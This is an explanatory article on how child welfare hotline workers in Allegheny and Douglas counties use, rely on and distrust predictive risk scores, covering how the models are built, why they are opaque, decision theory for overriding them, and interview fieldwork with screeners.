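# How caseworkers use and distrust algorithmic risk scores

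## What a risk score is and how it reaches a caseworker

A child protection risk score is a number that a statistical model computes from government records about a family. It estimates how likely a later event is, usually a court removing a child from home within two years. Agencies in several parts of the United States, and a few elsewhere, show these scores to the staff who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff, not the model, make that decision. They usually cannot find out why a score is high or low, but they have information about the case that the model lacks.

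American agencies receive reports about more than seven million children a year and investigate roughly half of the reports. A needless investigation burdens and often stigmatises a family, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. Researchers have most closely studied how workers use the scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million inhabitants and includes Pittsburgh. The county's agency has unusually rich data, and its experience may not carry over to other agencies.

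### From the phone call to the decision

In an invented case, a school counsellor in Pittsburgh phones the county's child protection hotline about a nine-year-old boy. He has come to school hungry all week and told her that nobody is home at night. He lives with his mother and thirteen-year-old sister. The counsellor adds that the father moved to Ohio in the spring and that the mother has just started working nights.

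Her call is a referral, a report to the agency that a child may be abused or neglected. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every referral that alleges abuse or severe neglect. These made up 17 percent of referrals in 2015, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The county uses the score only for the remaining referrals, mostly allegations of neglect like the counsellor's, which it may screen in (send for investigation) or screen out (close without one).

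The call screener checks the caller's information against official records, adds anyone missing from the household and looks each person up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (the Allegheny tool), which the county has used since August 2016. The tool scores every child in the home from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest), in whole numbers, but shows the screener only the highest score. She considers that score together with the allegation and recommends a decision to her supervisor, who makes the ruling.

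When a referral's highest score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a notice that the high-risk protocol applies instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in". According to a 2024 Allegheny County Department of Human Services review of research on the tool, a low-risk protocol sets the decision to "screen out" when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) point out in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that closing a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but investigating a low-risk one does not. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county.) The rules have changed over the years, and there was no low-risk protocol before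 2018.

If the supervisor screens the boy's referral in, an investigator from a regional office has 60 days to visit the home, talk to teachers and relatives, and finish the investigation. Neither the investigator nor any caseworker who later takes on the family ever sees the score. AP reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know it either. The screener almost never hears how a case turned out, so she has little chance to learn from experience whether a score of 16 was a good guide.

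Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, took a different approach when it introduced the Douglas County Decision Aide (the Douglas tool) in February 2019. Teams of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers meet each morning to discuss the previous day's referrals. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes a debate about when the team should see the score. Seeing it first might save time, but staff worried that a team that saw a high score would screen the referral in without further thought. After a four-week trial, the county chose to reveal the score only after the team had reached a decision, which the team could then revise. No score triggers a default decision, although managers planned to review high-scoring referrals that a team wanted to close. The county also considered giving investigators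 the score, since some would wonder why they had been sent to look into an innocuous allegation, but decided against it for fear of interfering with their clinical judgement.

### How the number is made

Developers build a predictive risk model from past referrals whose outcomes are known. For the Douglas tool, they assembled 221,519 records from the Denver area and neighbouring Larimer County, each describing one child on one referral between January 2015 and September 2016. Each record contained the facts available in state databases at the time of the call and whether the child was removed from home within 24 months, which was the outcome the model was built to predict. The developers fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest.

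The Douglas model is a logistic regression. If p is the probability of removal and x₁, x₂ and so on are the predictors (the number of referrals in the past year, say, or a parent's age), then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

and fitting the model means choosing the weights b that best reproduce the known outcomes. A technique called the lasso caps the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Of the 460 predictors, 218 describe the family's use of public benefits and 155 its history with child protection. Race is not among them.

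Allegheny draws on a wider range of records. Its data system links 21 sources, including records of county jail bookings and publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The paper cites critics who object that appearing in these records is largely a sign of poverty. Drug treatment that a family pays for privately does not show up in them.

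The worker sees a score from 1 to 20, not the probability p. To produce it, the developers sort the predicted probabilities from lowest to highest and cut the list into twenty equal groups. The bottom 5 percent of referrals get a 1 and the top 5 percent get a 20. The score is a rank, so a 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10. The rank also depends on the comparison group. The developers set the Douglas cut-offs using data from the whole Denver area, and because Douglas families have lower risk than their neighbours, Douglas teams see more low scores than high ones.

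*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports how likely children in Douglas County were to be removed from their homes at different scores. Children who scored under 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within 24 months, compared with 35 percent for those who scored 20, the highest possible score. This difference, at least sevenfold, shows that the score carries information. But about 65 of every 100 children who score 20 will still be living at home two years later, so a worker who doubts that such a child will be removed is more likely to be right than wrong.

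Removal is a decision made by caseworkers and judges, and a child can suffer harm at home without being removed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", although the model estimates the likelihood of removal. Developers choose such targets partly because the records contain them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in Latin America, trained on data about 3.9 million children. Officials read its output as the risk that a child's rights would be violated, but the model predicted entry into a programme that separates children from their families. Of five candidate targets, this was the one the model could predict best, but it was not the closest to a violation of rights.

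The Douglas developers checked their model against harm more directly. About 27 percent of the severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents in their data involved a child who had scored 19 or 20 on a referral more than 60 days earlier. A tenth of referrals score that high. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance, because a child with several earlier referrals was counted at the highest of their scores. Even so, it suggests that a model trained on removals also detects some danger.

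The score does not reflect what the caller alleges. The Douglas model uses the number of people named in a referral and their roles, but trainers told staff that scores "would not reflect anything about the current allegations". In the invented case, the boy's hunger and his nights alone have no effect on his score of 16. His father's old jail booking does affect it, even though the father now lives in Ohio, because the Allegheny model uses the records of every parent on the referral. Facts that the worker has and the model lacks are called contextual knowledge. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) argues that a prediction that ignores the current report cannot fully match the legal standard for screening.

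### The forms that came before

Agencies scored families before these models existed. About two thirds of American states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of forms with fixed questions that a worker answers about the family. Each answer adds or subtracts points, and the total gives a risk level. The weights are usually the same in every state and county that uses the form. A predictive risk model takes its inputs from databases instead, and its developers can fit the weights to local records.

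The older instruments differ from the newer ones more in who supplies the facts than in the statistics. Many of the older ones were also built with regression analysis. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 publications on child welfare algorithms and found that 28 used regression models of some kind and 30 relied on psychometric scales. A worker who fills in a form knows every item on it and can see which answer raised the total. The worker can also make mistakes or slant the answers, which is one of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' main complaints about such forms.

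The department cites a Californian comparison between a predictive model and a form that workers complete. Of the children the model ranked in the top 7 percent, 75 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50 percent of an equally large group that the form ranked highest. This is good evidence that the model is better at sorting families by their future contact with the agency, but weaker evidence about maltreatment that never reaches the agency's files.

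Allegheny had no such form before 2016. Screeners read the linked records and used their judgement. The department says they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels come from the model's scores, applied in retrospect, so the figures measure how far screeners' decisions differed from the model, but not how often the screeners were wrong to differ.

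### Why a worker cannot see inside

Opacity is the worker's inability to find out what went into a score or why it came out as it did. It can have different causes. A company that sells a model may treat the variables and weights as trade secrets, so that even the agency cannot pass them on. An agency may have the details but keep them from its staff, perhaps because it fears that workers would adjust their entries to get the score they want. Or the model may be too complex for a person to follow, even if every weight is disclosed.

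Allegheny County admits in its review of the research that screeners did not know which data went into a score or how much each item counted. Trade secrecy does not explain this, since university researchers built the model and the county published a list of the variables in the model's first version.

In Douglas County, the developers chose a lasso regression over XGBoost, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees. XGBoost predicted removals better, but the regression was easier to interpret and deploy. It is easier to interpret for an analyst, who can read the list of weights, but a team member sees a dial with the score and a chart of removal rates, and cannot tell from either which records produced the score.

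The remedy depends on why caseworkers can't understand a score. Better contract terms can address a vendor's secrecy, and managers who haven't explained the score can do so at any time. If nobody can follow the model, neither step helps, and the agency needs a simpler model or an added method of explanation.

### Where the tools run in 2026

The Allegheny tool is still in use, and the county has rebuilt it several times. Version 2 replaced the original in late 2018, and Rittenhouse and colleagues name version 3, introduced in July 2019, as the most recent. The first version also predicted whether a family would be reported again. The county dropped that target because predicting it meant a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

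Similar tools have spread unevenly. In 2024 the county listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) as users of such tools. Some agencies use a model later, during the investigation. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examines that use with data from a sample of 121 counties in eight states, which is not a count of the counties using a model. Oregon has stopped using its tool, and California abandoned plans for one.

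### Trust and reliance

Trust, in this field, is a worker's belief that a score is informative and fit for the decision at hand. Reliance is how far the score changes what the worker decides, whatever she believes about it. For a given referral, one can write it as a difference:

reliance = P(screen in, score shown) − P(screen in, same referral, no score shown)

A positive difference means the score made the worker more likely to investigate, and a negative difference means it made her less likely to. Nobody can observe both terms for the same worker and the same call. A decision that agrees with the score is therefore weak evidence that the score influenced it, because the worker might have made the same decision anyway. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing groups. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a trial with 4,681 observations in which screening teams could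 consult a removal-risk score for randomly chosen families but not for the others.

How much a caseworker trusts a risk score can easily differ from how much she relies on it. Some Allegheny screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. A screener who follows the tool for these reasons relies on a score she does not trust. Another may think the scores are excellent but never change a decision because of them, since they keep confirming what she had already concluded. Staff who are required to look up a score they consider useless may do so and then decide as before, which Eiermann and colleagues call symbolic compliance. An agency that counts how often its staff open the tool will record all three kinds of worker as users.

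Caseworkers can also rely on a score too much or too little. Overreliance means following a score when the available evidence weighs against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Underreliance means ignoring a score that would have improved the decision, and the corresponding tendency is called algorithm aversion. Both terms assume a standard for the right decision, which the outcome of a single case does not supply. Suppose a Douglas County team closes a referral with a score of 20 and the child is not later removed. By the county's own figures, about two in three children with that score are not removed, so the outcome cannot show whether the team had information the model lacked or was lucky.

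## Theory: when a worker should depart from a score

A worker's response to a score must be judged by what she could have known when she decided. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, comparing decisions with the best ones possible given the information available at the time. Applying this standard to a child protection hotline requires some notation.

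Let x stand for the records a model uses and Y for its prediction target, so that Y = 1 if the child is removed from home within two years and Y = 0 otherwise. The score conveys an estimate of P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of removal given those records. The worker has had time to read only part of x, but she also has contextual knowledge, u, such as what the caller said and who lives in the home now. She has to judge Y*, which is what the decision properly depends on, such as whether the child is in danger today. The asterisk comes from *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which studies the gap between what models predict and what decision-makers care about.

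A worker can have two separate reasons to depart from a score. She may know something about the case that changes the probability of Y, the outcome the model predicts, or Y may be a poor stand-in for Y*, the outcome that matters. Adding records to the model can help when it lacks facts, but not when it predicts the wrong outcome.

### Facts missing from the records

Suppose for now that removal is exactly what the worker should care about. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give a rule for yes-or-no decisions. Under this rule, a worker should act when the odds of the event, p / (1 − p), exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If an agency thinks that missing a child is five times as bad as a needless investigation, its workers should investigate when the odds exceed 0.2, which is a probability of about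 17 percent.

A team in Douglas County has a referral with a score of 20. Children with that score have a 35 percent chance of removal, so the odds are 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54, and the rule tells the team to investigate. But the caller also mentioned that the children's grandmother moved in last month and looks after them every evening, which no database records. Assume that, among families with the same records, this fact is four times as common when the child stays at home as when the child is later removed. Bayes' rule in odds form is

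odds(Y | x, u) = odds(Y | x) × P(u | Y = 1, x) / P(u | Y = 0, x)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 1/4 here. It lowers the odds from 0.54 to 0.135, a probability of about 12 percent, so the team should now close the referral.

Screening teams aren't given likelihood ratios, and this one is invented. Still, one moderately strong fact can reverse the decision at the highest possible score. The calculation also depends on the probability that the score represents, which differs from place to place. In the large Colorado county that *Better Together?* describes, a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance of removal. Taking the same grandmother into account would lower that to 19 percent, and a team there should still investigate. The tool's screen displayed the percentages, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score.

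### Counting the same fact twice

The likelihood ratio compares families with the same records. Suppose the Douglas team opens the file and finds three earlier referrals for neglect. Among families in general, such a history might be three times as common in those whose child is later removed as in the rest. A team member who tripled the odds for this reason would raise them from 0.54 to 1.6, a probability of about 62 percent. But the Douglas developers gave their model 93 predictors describing past referrals, so the score of 20 already reflects this history. Every family with the same records has the same three referrals, so the correct ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 35 percent.

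To avoid this mistake, a worker has to know what went into the score. The Allegheny model uses county jail bookings, so its score already reflects a father's time in jail. The Douglas model has no criminal justice data on parents, so the same fact is mostly new evidence there, although the teams are supposed to search court records themselves. Suppose the fact has a likelihood ratio of 3 when it is new, and the worker should estimate the risk at 35 percent if the score includes it and 62 percent if it doesn't. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her best estimate is the average, about 48 percent, which is too high in Allegheny and too low in Douglas.

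Workers who can't see what a score includes may also ignore useful information. A worker who has learned to worry about double-counting may disregard what she knows about the grandmother, and investigate a family she had reason to leave alone. Training can prevent some of this. Douglas staff knew that scores leave out the current allegation, so they could treat most of what a caller said as new. Some overlap still remains, because a child who comes to school hungry is more likely to have a history of neglect referrals.

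Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake does more harm than the advice does good. In their model, a person and an AI system each draw on a pool of small clues, and the overlap coefficient λ is the share of the system's clues that the person already has:

λ = (clues both have) / (clues the system has)

A person's gain from advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. If she treats the advice as independent of what she already knows, the penalty grows as the two overlap more. At low overlap, the advice still helps her. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak system makes her decisions worse than having no advice, even though the advice is informative. At high overlap, the best decisions always come from either the person alone or the system alone.

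Child protection seems to be a case of high overlap, since workers in the *Better Together?* county could look up nearly everything the model used. But the theory assumes that a person who has a clue weighs it properly, which is doubtful at a hotline. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) notes that reading the full history of everyone named in a call could take hours, and that staff may let a father's recent criminal record decide one referral but ignore it in a similar one. A score can help such workers even if it adds no new information, because the model weighs the same record the same way every time.

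The best evidence that trained professionals double-count comes from radiology. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the system did not use, did improve them. The radiologists' answers fitted a model in which they gave the AI too little weight and also double-counted, treating its reading of the X-ray as independent of their own. The double-counting made some diagnoses worse, since too little weight alone would only have reduced the benefit. The researchers judged accuracy against a panel of five specialists. Child protection has no such panel, and no comparable experiment has measured double-counting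 among hotline workers.

### Predicting one event and deciding on another

The Douglas model predicts whether a child will be removed within 24 months *if the referral is screened in*. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the Allegheny developers chose removal for two reasons. First, it is directly observable and, in their view, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. Second, hotline staff do not decide on removals, so a high score is less likely to cause the removal it predicts. These are good statistical reasons, but a screener has to make a different judgment, which is whether somebody should visit the family.

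Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment, the oracle test, to separate errors in prediction from problems with the choice of what to predict. In it, an oracle predicts with perfect accuracy which children will enter foster care. Nothing a worker knows about a child's grandmother could improve these predictions, so any remaining reason to depart from them must come from the choice of foster care entry as the target.

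Workers still have several reasons to depart from a score. In the county studied in *Better Together?*, state law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. A family with a long history may score 20, but the team should not investigate if the call does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them. Timing is another reason, since a child may be in danger tonight but never enter foster care, because an aunt takes her in.

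The oracle also cannot tell the worker whether an investigation would help. For that she would need to compare two probabilities:

benefit = P(harm without an investigation) − P(harm with an investigation)

Suppose one child has a 40 percent risk of harm without an investigation and 38 percent with one, perhaps because the family already receives every service the county offers. Another child has a 15 percent risk that an investigation would cut to 5 percent. A ranking by risk puts the first child higher, but an agency that can investigate only one case should choose the second, because the investigation would reduce the risk more. *Better Together?* suggests that the teams in its trial may have considered how much an investigation would help as well as the level of risk.

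Past decisions also distort the records themselves. Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which a recorded target can mislead, and all five can arise in child protection. One is measurement error: removal is not the same as harm. The other four arise because the agency's own decisions affect what happens next and what anyone records:

- An investigation can lead to help that prevents a removal. The model may then learn that such families were never at much risk, and underestimate the risk of exactly those who respond best to help.
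- Some outcomes are visible only after an investigation. The Allegheny developers had 76,964 referral records but trained and tested their models on the 46,503 that staff had screened in.
- If staff investigated some kinds of families more readily than others, the training data over-represent those families.
- If staff acted on facts that no database holds, such as how frightened a caller sounded, no statistical correction based on the records can fully undo the effect.

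The last problem is that the contextual facts that let a worker improve on a score today also influenced the decisions the developers used to train the model.

A worker can have good reason to depart from a score she trusts when it predicts something other than what she has to decide. Allegheny screeners have complained about this mismatch. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that the risk a tool assesses is only one factor in whether to investigate. A screener can fully believe that a child is at high risk of being removed from home and still be right to close the referral.

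### The case for following the score

The argument so far assumes that workers use context well, but research gives reason to doubt this. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical predictions with experts' judgements and concluded that statistical models are generally significantly more accurate than experts at prediction. Chouldechova and colleagues report that decades of research and several large meta-analyses have largely upheld his conclusion.

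Letting an expert revise a model's answer often doesn't improve it. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found that people working with AI systems did worse, on average, than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better. An agency that lets its workers make the final decision may therefore lose accuracy.

What a worker calls "context" may also be bias or noise. Chouldechova and colleagues mention workers who may give too much weight to a recent, unrelated case in which a child died, or who treat a high-crime neighbourhood as a sign of drug use they cannot observe. In the notation used here, such a worker applies a ratio of 4 to a fact whose true ratio, given the records, may be close to 1. She will see this as professional judgement, and her written reasons may look the same as those of a colleague who has learned something important.

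Workload can also lead a worker to depart from a score. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that officials who deal directly with the public have considerable discretion, and Eiermann and colleagues draw on him to describe how such officials use it to get the job done under practical constraints. A worker can use discretion to respond to a fact that no rule covers or to close a referral because the investigators are overloaded, and the override looks the same in the data in both cases.

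Data from Douglas County give the sceptics some support. Vaithianathan and colleagues applied their model to referrals from January 2016 to April 2017, before the county had a tool. Staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children who would have scored 20. Of those screened out, 27 percent were referred again and placed outside the home within two years. If staff had usually been acting on facts as strong as the grandmother's arrival, the figure should have been nearer 12 percent. A drop from 35 to 27 percent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which is weak evidence of safety. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate analyses, and it may make the staff's decisions look better than they were, since a child is less likely to be removed from a family that nobody visits.

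Research on statistical prediction is a strong argument against workers re-estimating risk by hand from the files, because they would be competing with the model at the task it was built for. The research has much less bearing on facts outside the files, and none on legal standards or the benefit of an investigation. The Allegheny tool's developers, Chouldechova and colleagues, similarly ruled out full automation because the tool could miss an acute incident described in the call.

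### Why agreement is a poor measure

A high rate of agreement with scores does not show that workers use them well, since workers may agree with a score that had no influence on them. Researchers often use a stricter measure, set out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which counts accepting an incorrect recommendation as overreliance and rejecting a correct one as underreliance. Some also record people's decisions before and after they see the advice, and count how often they switch from a wrong answer to a right one. This distinguishes decisions that the advice changed from those that happened to match it. Both methods still grade each decision by its outcome, which works badly for forecasts. If "correct" means that the child was later removed, a Douglas team that investigates every child with a score of 20 would count as overrelying on the tool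 in 65 of 100 cases. Yet under the 17 percent rule, it was right to investigate every time, unless it knew something that lowered the risk.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a definition that avoids this. They look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, and define the reliance level as the share in which she goes with the system:

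γ = P(final decision = system's recommendation | the two recommendations differ)

A worker overrelies on a score if she relies on it more than a perfectly rational decision-maker would given the same information, and underrelies if she relies on it less.

A worker who follows the tool the right number of times can still follow it in the wrong cases. In an invented example, a worker disagrees with the tool's default on 100 referrals. On the information available, the default is the better decision in 60 of them and her own view is better in the other 40. She follows the default 60 times, which is the right number, but chooses those 60 at random. She will make the better decision in about 52 referrals, 36 where she rightly follows the default and 16 where she rightly keeps to her own view. If she had always followed the default, she would have made the better decision in 60.

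Guo and colleagues call this shortfall discrimination loss, which arises because she cannot tell which cases call for an override. They distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall. Urging her to agree with the score more often could raise her to 60 at most. To do better, she has to learn to recognise the 40 referrals where her own view is better, and knowing what information goes into the score would help. The framework also weights each mistake by how much worse the chosen option was, so a wrong choice between two nearly equal options barely counts.

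The measure requires a record of what the worker would have decided without the score. Douglas County's procedure can supply one because its teams reach a decision before they see the score. Allegheny screeners enter their own ratings of risk and safety before they run the tool, which is a partial substitute. The measure also requires a recommendation to compare with the worker's decisions. Allegheny's high-risk protocol provides one, but a score of 13 alone does not, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off.

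Theory does not settle whether hotline screeners are likely to rely on a score too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias, or over-reliance, mostly concerns diagnosis, as in cockpits and clinics, where the truth is in principle knowable at the time. Research on algorithm aversion, or under-reliance, mostly concerns forecasts of how people will behave. A screener does some of both, because she considers whether a child is safe now and what may happen later.

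### Telling good overrides from bad ones

If workers' contextual knowledge is real, their decisions should contain information that the score lacks. Guo and colleagues (2025) built a test of this. An analyst fits one model that predicts the outcome from the score alone and another that also uses the workers' decisions, then calculates how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the second. If the gain is close to zero, the workers' departures from the score are, taken together, noise. Comparing a model that uses only the decisions with the one that uses both shows how much useful information in the score the workers leave unused.

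The test depends on which outcome is measured. Removal from the home is a poor choice because an investigation can itself lead to removal, so referrals closed without investigation will look safer than they were. Hospital records of injuries are better because they include children whom nobody investigated. But an investigation that protects a child also prevents the injury, so a sound decision to investigate may look like a false alarm. Randomly giving the score to some teams and not others avoids this problem when testing whether access to scores helps, but it does not show which individual overrides were good.

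Written reasons would help with that, provided workers record them before the outcome is known. An analyst can check a specific reason such as "the father moved out in March", but not a vague one such as "we know this family". She can find out whether the model's records already reflected the father's move, and whether children did well in the referrals that workers closed for that reason. Differences between supervisors are also a warning sign. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Allegheny supervisors varied in how often they overrode the high-risk default, which suggests that some overrides depended on who was on duty, unless the supervisors handled different kinds of referrals.

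Faulty scores offer another test of whether a worker has real information. If she does, she should depart more often from wrong scores than from right ones, even if she doesn't know that any are wrong. A technical fault that produced faulty scores in Allegheny let De-Arteaga and colleagues check this.

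## Fieldwork in Allegheny County: working with a score nobody explained

Records of past decisions show whether a worker followed a score, but not why. In July 2021, when the Allegheny tool was five years old, researchers went to the county's hotline to watch staff use it and interview them about it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews over two visits.

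The researchers interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and watched all but two of them at work, asking them to think aloud as they made decisions. The screeners took 32 calls with a researcher beside them, and 7 of those calls led to a recommendation made with the tool. Two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes more cases from the same visits, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

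Thirteen people is a small sample, although the hotline had only 23 screener positions in 2019, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The visits can show what reasons workers give for following or rejecting a score, but not how common each reason is. The researchers also did not follow the families afterwards, so when a worker disagreed with a score, nobody knows which was right.

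### Facts the score left out

Workers decided how far to follow a score mainly by looking at what the caller alleged and who was involved. In one case, a high score seemed to come mostly from the father's records. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and with no other sign of immediate danger, staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff screened the referral in.

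Both decisions rested on a fact that the model lacked and that plausibly changed the risk to the child. They went in opposite directions, which suggests that staff don't bring up context only when they want to close a referral. Cheng and colleagues saw two more cases in which context made a screener more worried than the tool's score did. In one, a friend had reported a single mother of four for using drugs and neglecting her children, and the score was 11. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, bad teeth and an earlier truancy report, and said one or two of these alone would not have been enough. In the other, the low-risk protocol applied to a girl whose mother was allegedly withholding the girl's psychiatric medicine. An earlier report had alleged the same thing, and the screener wanted to override the default and investigate.

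Workers also discounted high scores that they attributed to "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. One screener said that a custody battle can produce so many referrals that the tool will eventually recommend an investigation, whatever the latest call alleges. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services report on version 2 of the tool cites custody disputes as one reason the tool no longer predicts whether a family will be reported again. But version 2 still uses the number of past referrals as a predictor, so repeated reports from a custody dispute can still raise a score.

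A screener who knows why the earlier calls came in has information that the model lacks, since the model only counts the calls. But this is less reliable evidence than the fact that a father is in jail, because the screener has to infer a caller's motive from a phone conversation, and a parent with a grudge may still be telling the truth.

Some workers also doubted that old criminal records were still relevant. One screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had a clean record for the past decade and seemed to have "started a new life". GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the same research, quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

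The developers of version 2 may have agreed with the screener, since its jail variables for parents go back only three years. But a separate variable records whether an alleged perpetrator has *ever* been in the county jail, so an old stay still affects the score if the parent is also the person accused. A screener who discounts a high score because of a ten-year-old sentence is correcting for a real influence only in that case. She had no way to tell whether the old sentence had affected the score.

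### Learning the score by guesswork

Workers remembered getting some basic training years earlier in how to run the tool and view the score. Few could recall anyone with authority explaining the model behind it, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked.

Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They would read through a family's records, guess the score and then run the tool to see who was closest. One called this a "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Hotline staff work in an open office, and they also talked over scores that puzzled them, such as a 19 on a referral whose allegations seemed minor.

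Some caseworkers experimented by running the tool without a family member, then adding the person back and running it again. This is a reasonable way to find out how much one person affects the score for one referral, but it reveals little about the model's general rules because adding a father, for example, changes several inputs at once, including the number of parents, his months in jail and his history with the agency.

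The display can also hide the effect, because it shows only the highest score of any child in the home. Suppose two half-siblings score 16 and 12, and leaving out the younger one's father would lower the 12 to 8. The screener sees 16 with or without the father and may conclude that he makes no difference.

Screeners sometimes corrected a mistaken belief about the score by experimenting with the tool. One told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran the tool on an old case after adding new allegations of neglect and a caregiver's drug use. The score went up. Unlike the Douglas model, version 2 of the Allegheny tool uses the broad type of allegation, though not its details. The county added this in 2018 because screeners asked for it. Three years later, several staff in the study were unsure whether the allegation counted or thought it hardly mattered.

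Other results made no sense to the people who saw them. A supervisor ran the tool more than once on a referral, with no apparent change to the inputs, and saw the score go from 14 to 7. Each score covers 5 percent of the ranking, so the family had dropped from just above the 65th percentile to about the 30th. Kawakami and colleagues do not identify the cause. The tool reads current records each time, so a change in a linked database between runs may have altered the score. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable, and one compared using it to "religious faith".

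The researchers compared what workers believed with the county's documents on version 2. The workers had most of it right:

| What workers thought raised a score | What version 2 did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals | Raised the score |
| A younger alleged victim | Raised the score |
| Contact with public services | Mixed: welfare benefits had not counted since November 2018, and a child's recent juvenile probation raised the score |
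| More people on the referral | Mixed: more parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raised it, but more children lowered it |

A screener who misjudges whether a factor raises or lowers the score can adjust for it in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a score of 17 for a family with five children, thinks the number of children has inflated it, and mentally lowers it to 14. If the model subtracts for each additional child, the family's size had already lowered the score, and her correction lowers it further.

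Even so, the workers may have been right that large families tend to get high scores. Only the highest score appears, so each additional child is another chance of a high number. The effect shows in the county's figures, where scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15 percent of children but the high-risk protocol applied to 24 percent of referrals. The weight on the number of children can therefore lower the score while the display rule raises it, and a worker who sees only the final number cannot separate the two effects.

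The belief about welfare also has some basis. Version 2 no longer used benefit records, but it did use several variables based on a poverty rate, as well as whether the child's birth was paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Workers who sensed that poor families scored higher could have been noticing the effect of these variables, or of jail and probation records.

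The comparison between workers' beliefs and the model is approximate. Cheng and colleagues state that version 2 was still in use when they published, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) labels scores from July 2019 on as version 3. If the county's date is right, the researchers were checking beliefs against a model that the county had already replaced. They also describe separate weights for drug problems and neurotic disorders, while the county's report on version 2 describes only whether a person had used behavioural health services and how recently. If researchers who had the documents struggled to establish what went into a score, screeners had little chance of doing so by experiment.

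### The argument for withholding the details

The county told workers little about how the model worked, partly because, according to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who understood it could manipulate what they entered to get the score they wanted. The county was more open with the public, publishing the list of variables in version 2 and offering the weights on request.

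The worry was reasonable, because screeners decide whom to add to a referral and which types of allegation to select, and both affect the score. One participant, who believed that allegations affected the score, did not want "to go super crazy" when entering them in case this raised it unfairly. This is a mild form of the behaviour the county feared, and it happened even though the county had explained little about how the score worked.

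Most of the model's inputs come from databases that screeners cannot edit. A screener who learned that the score includes jail records could avoid counting a father's sentence again in her own assessment, but she could not delete the record. The case for keeping inputs secret to prevent manipulation is strongest for the few items that screeners enter themselves, and those are the easiest to discover by rerunning the tool. Withholding the rest did little to prevent manipulation and left workers to guess what the score included.

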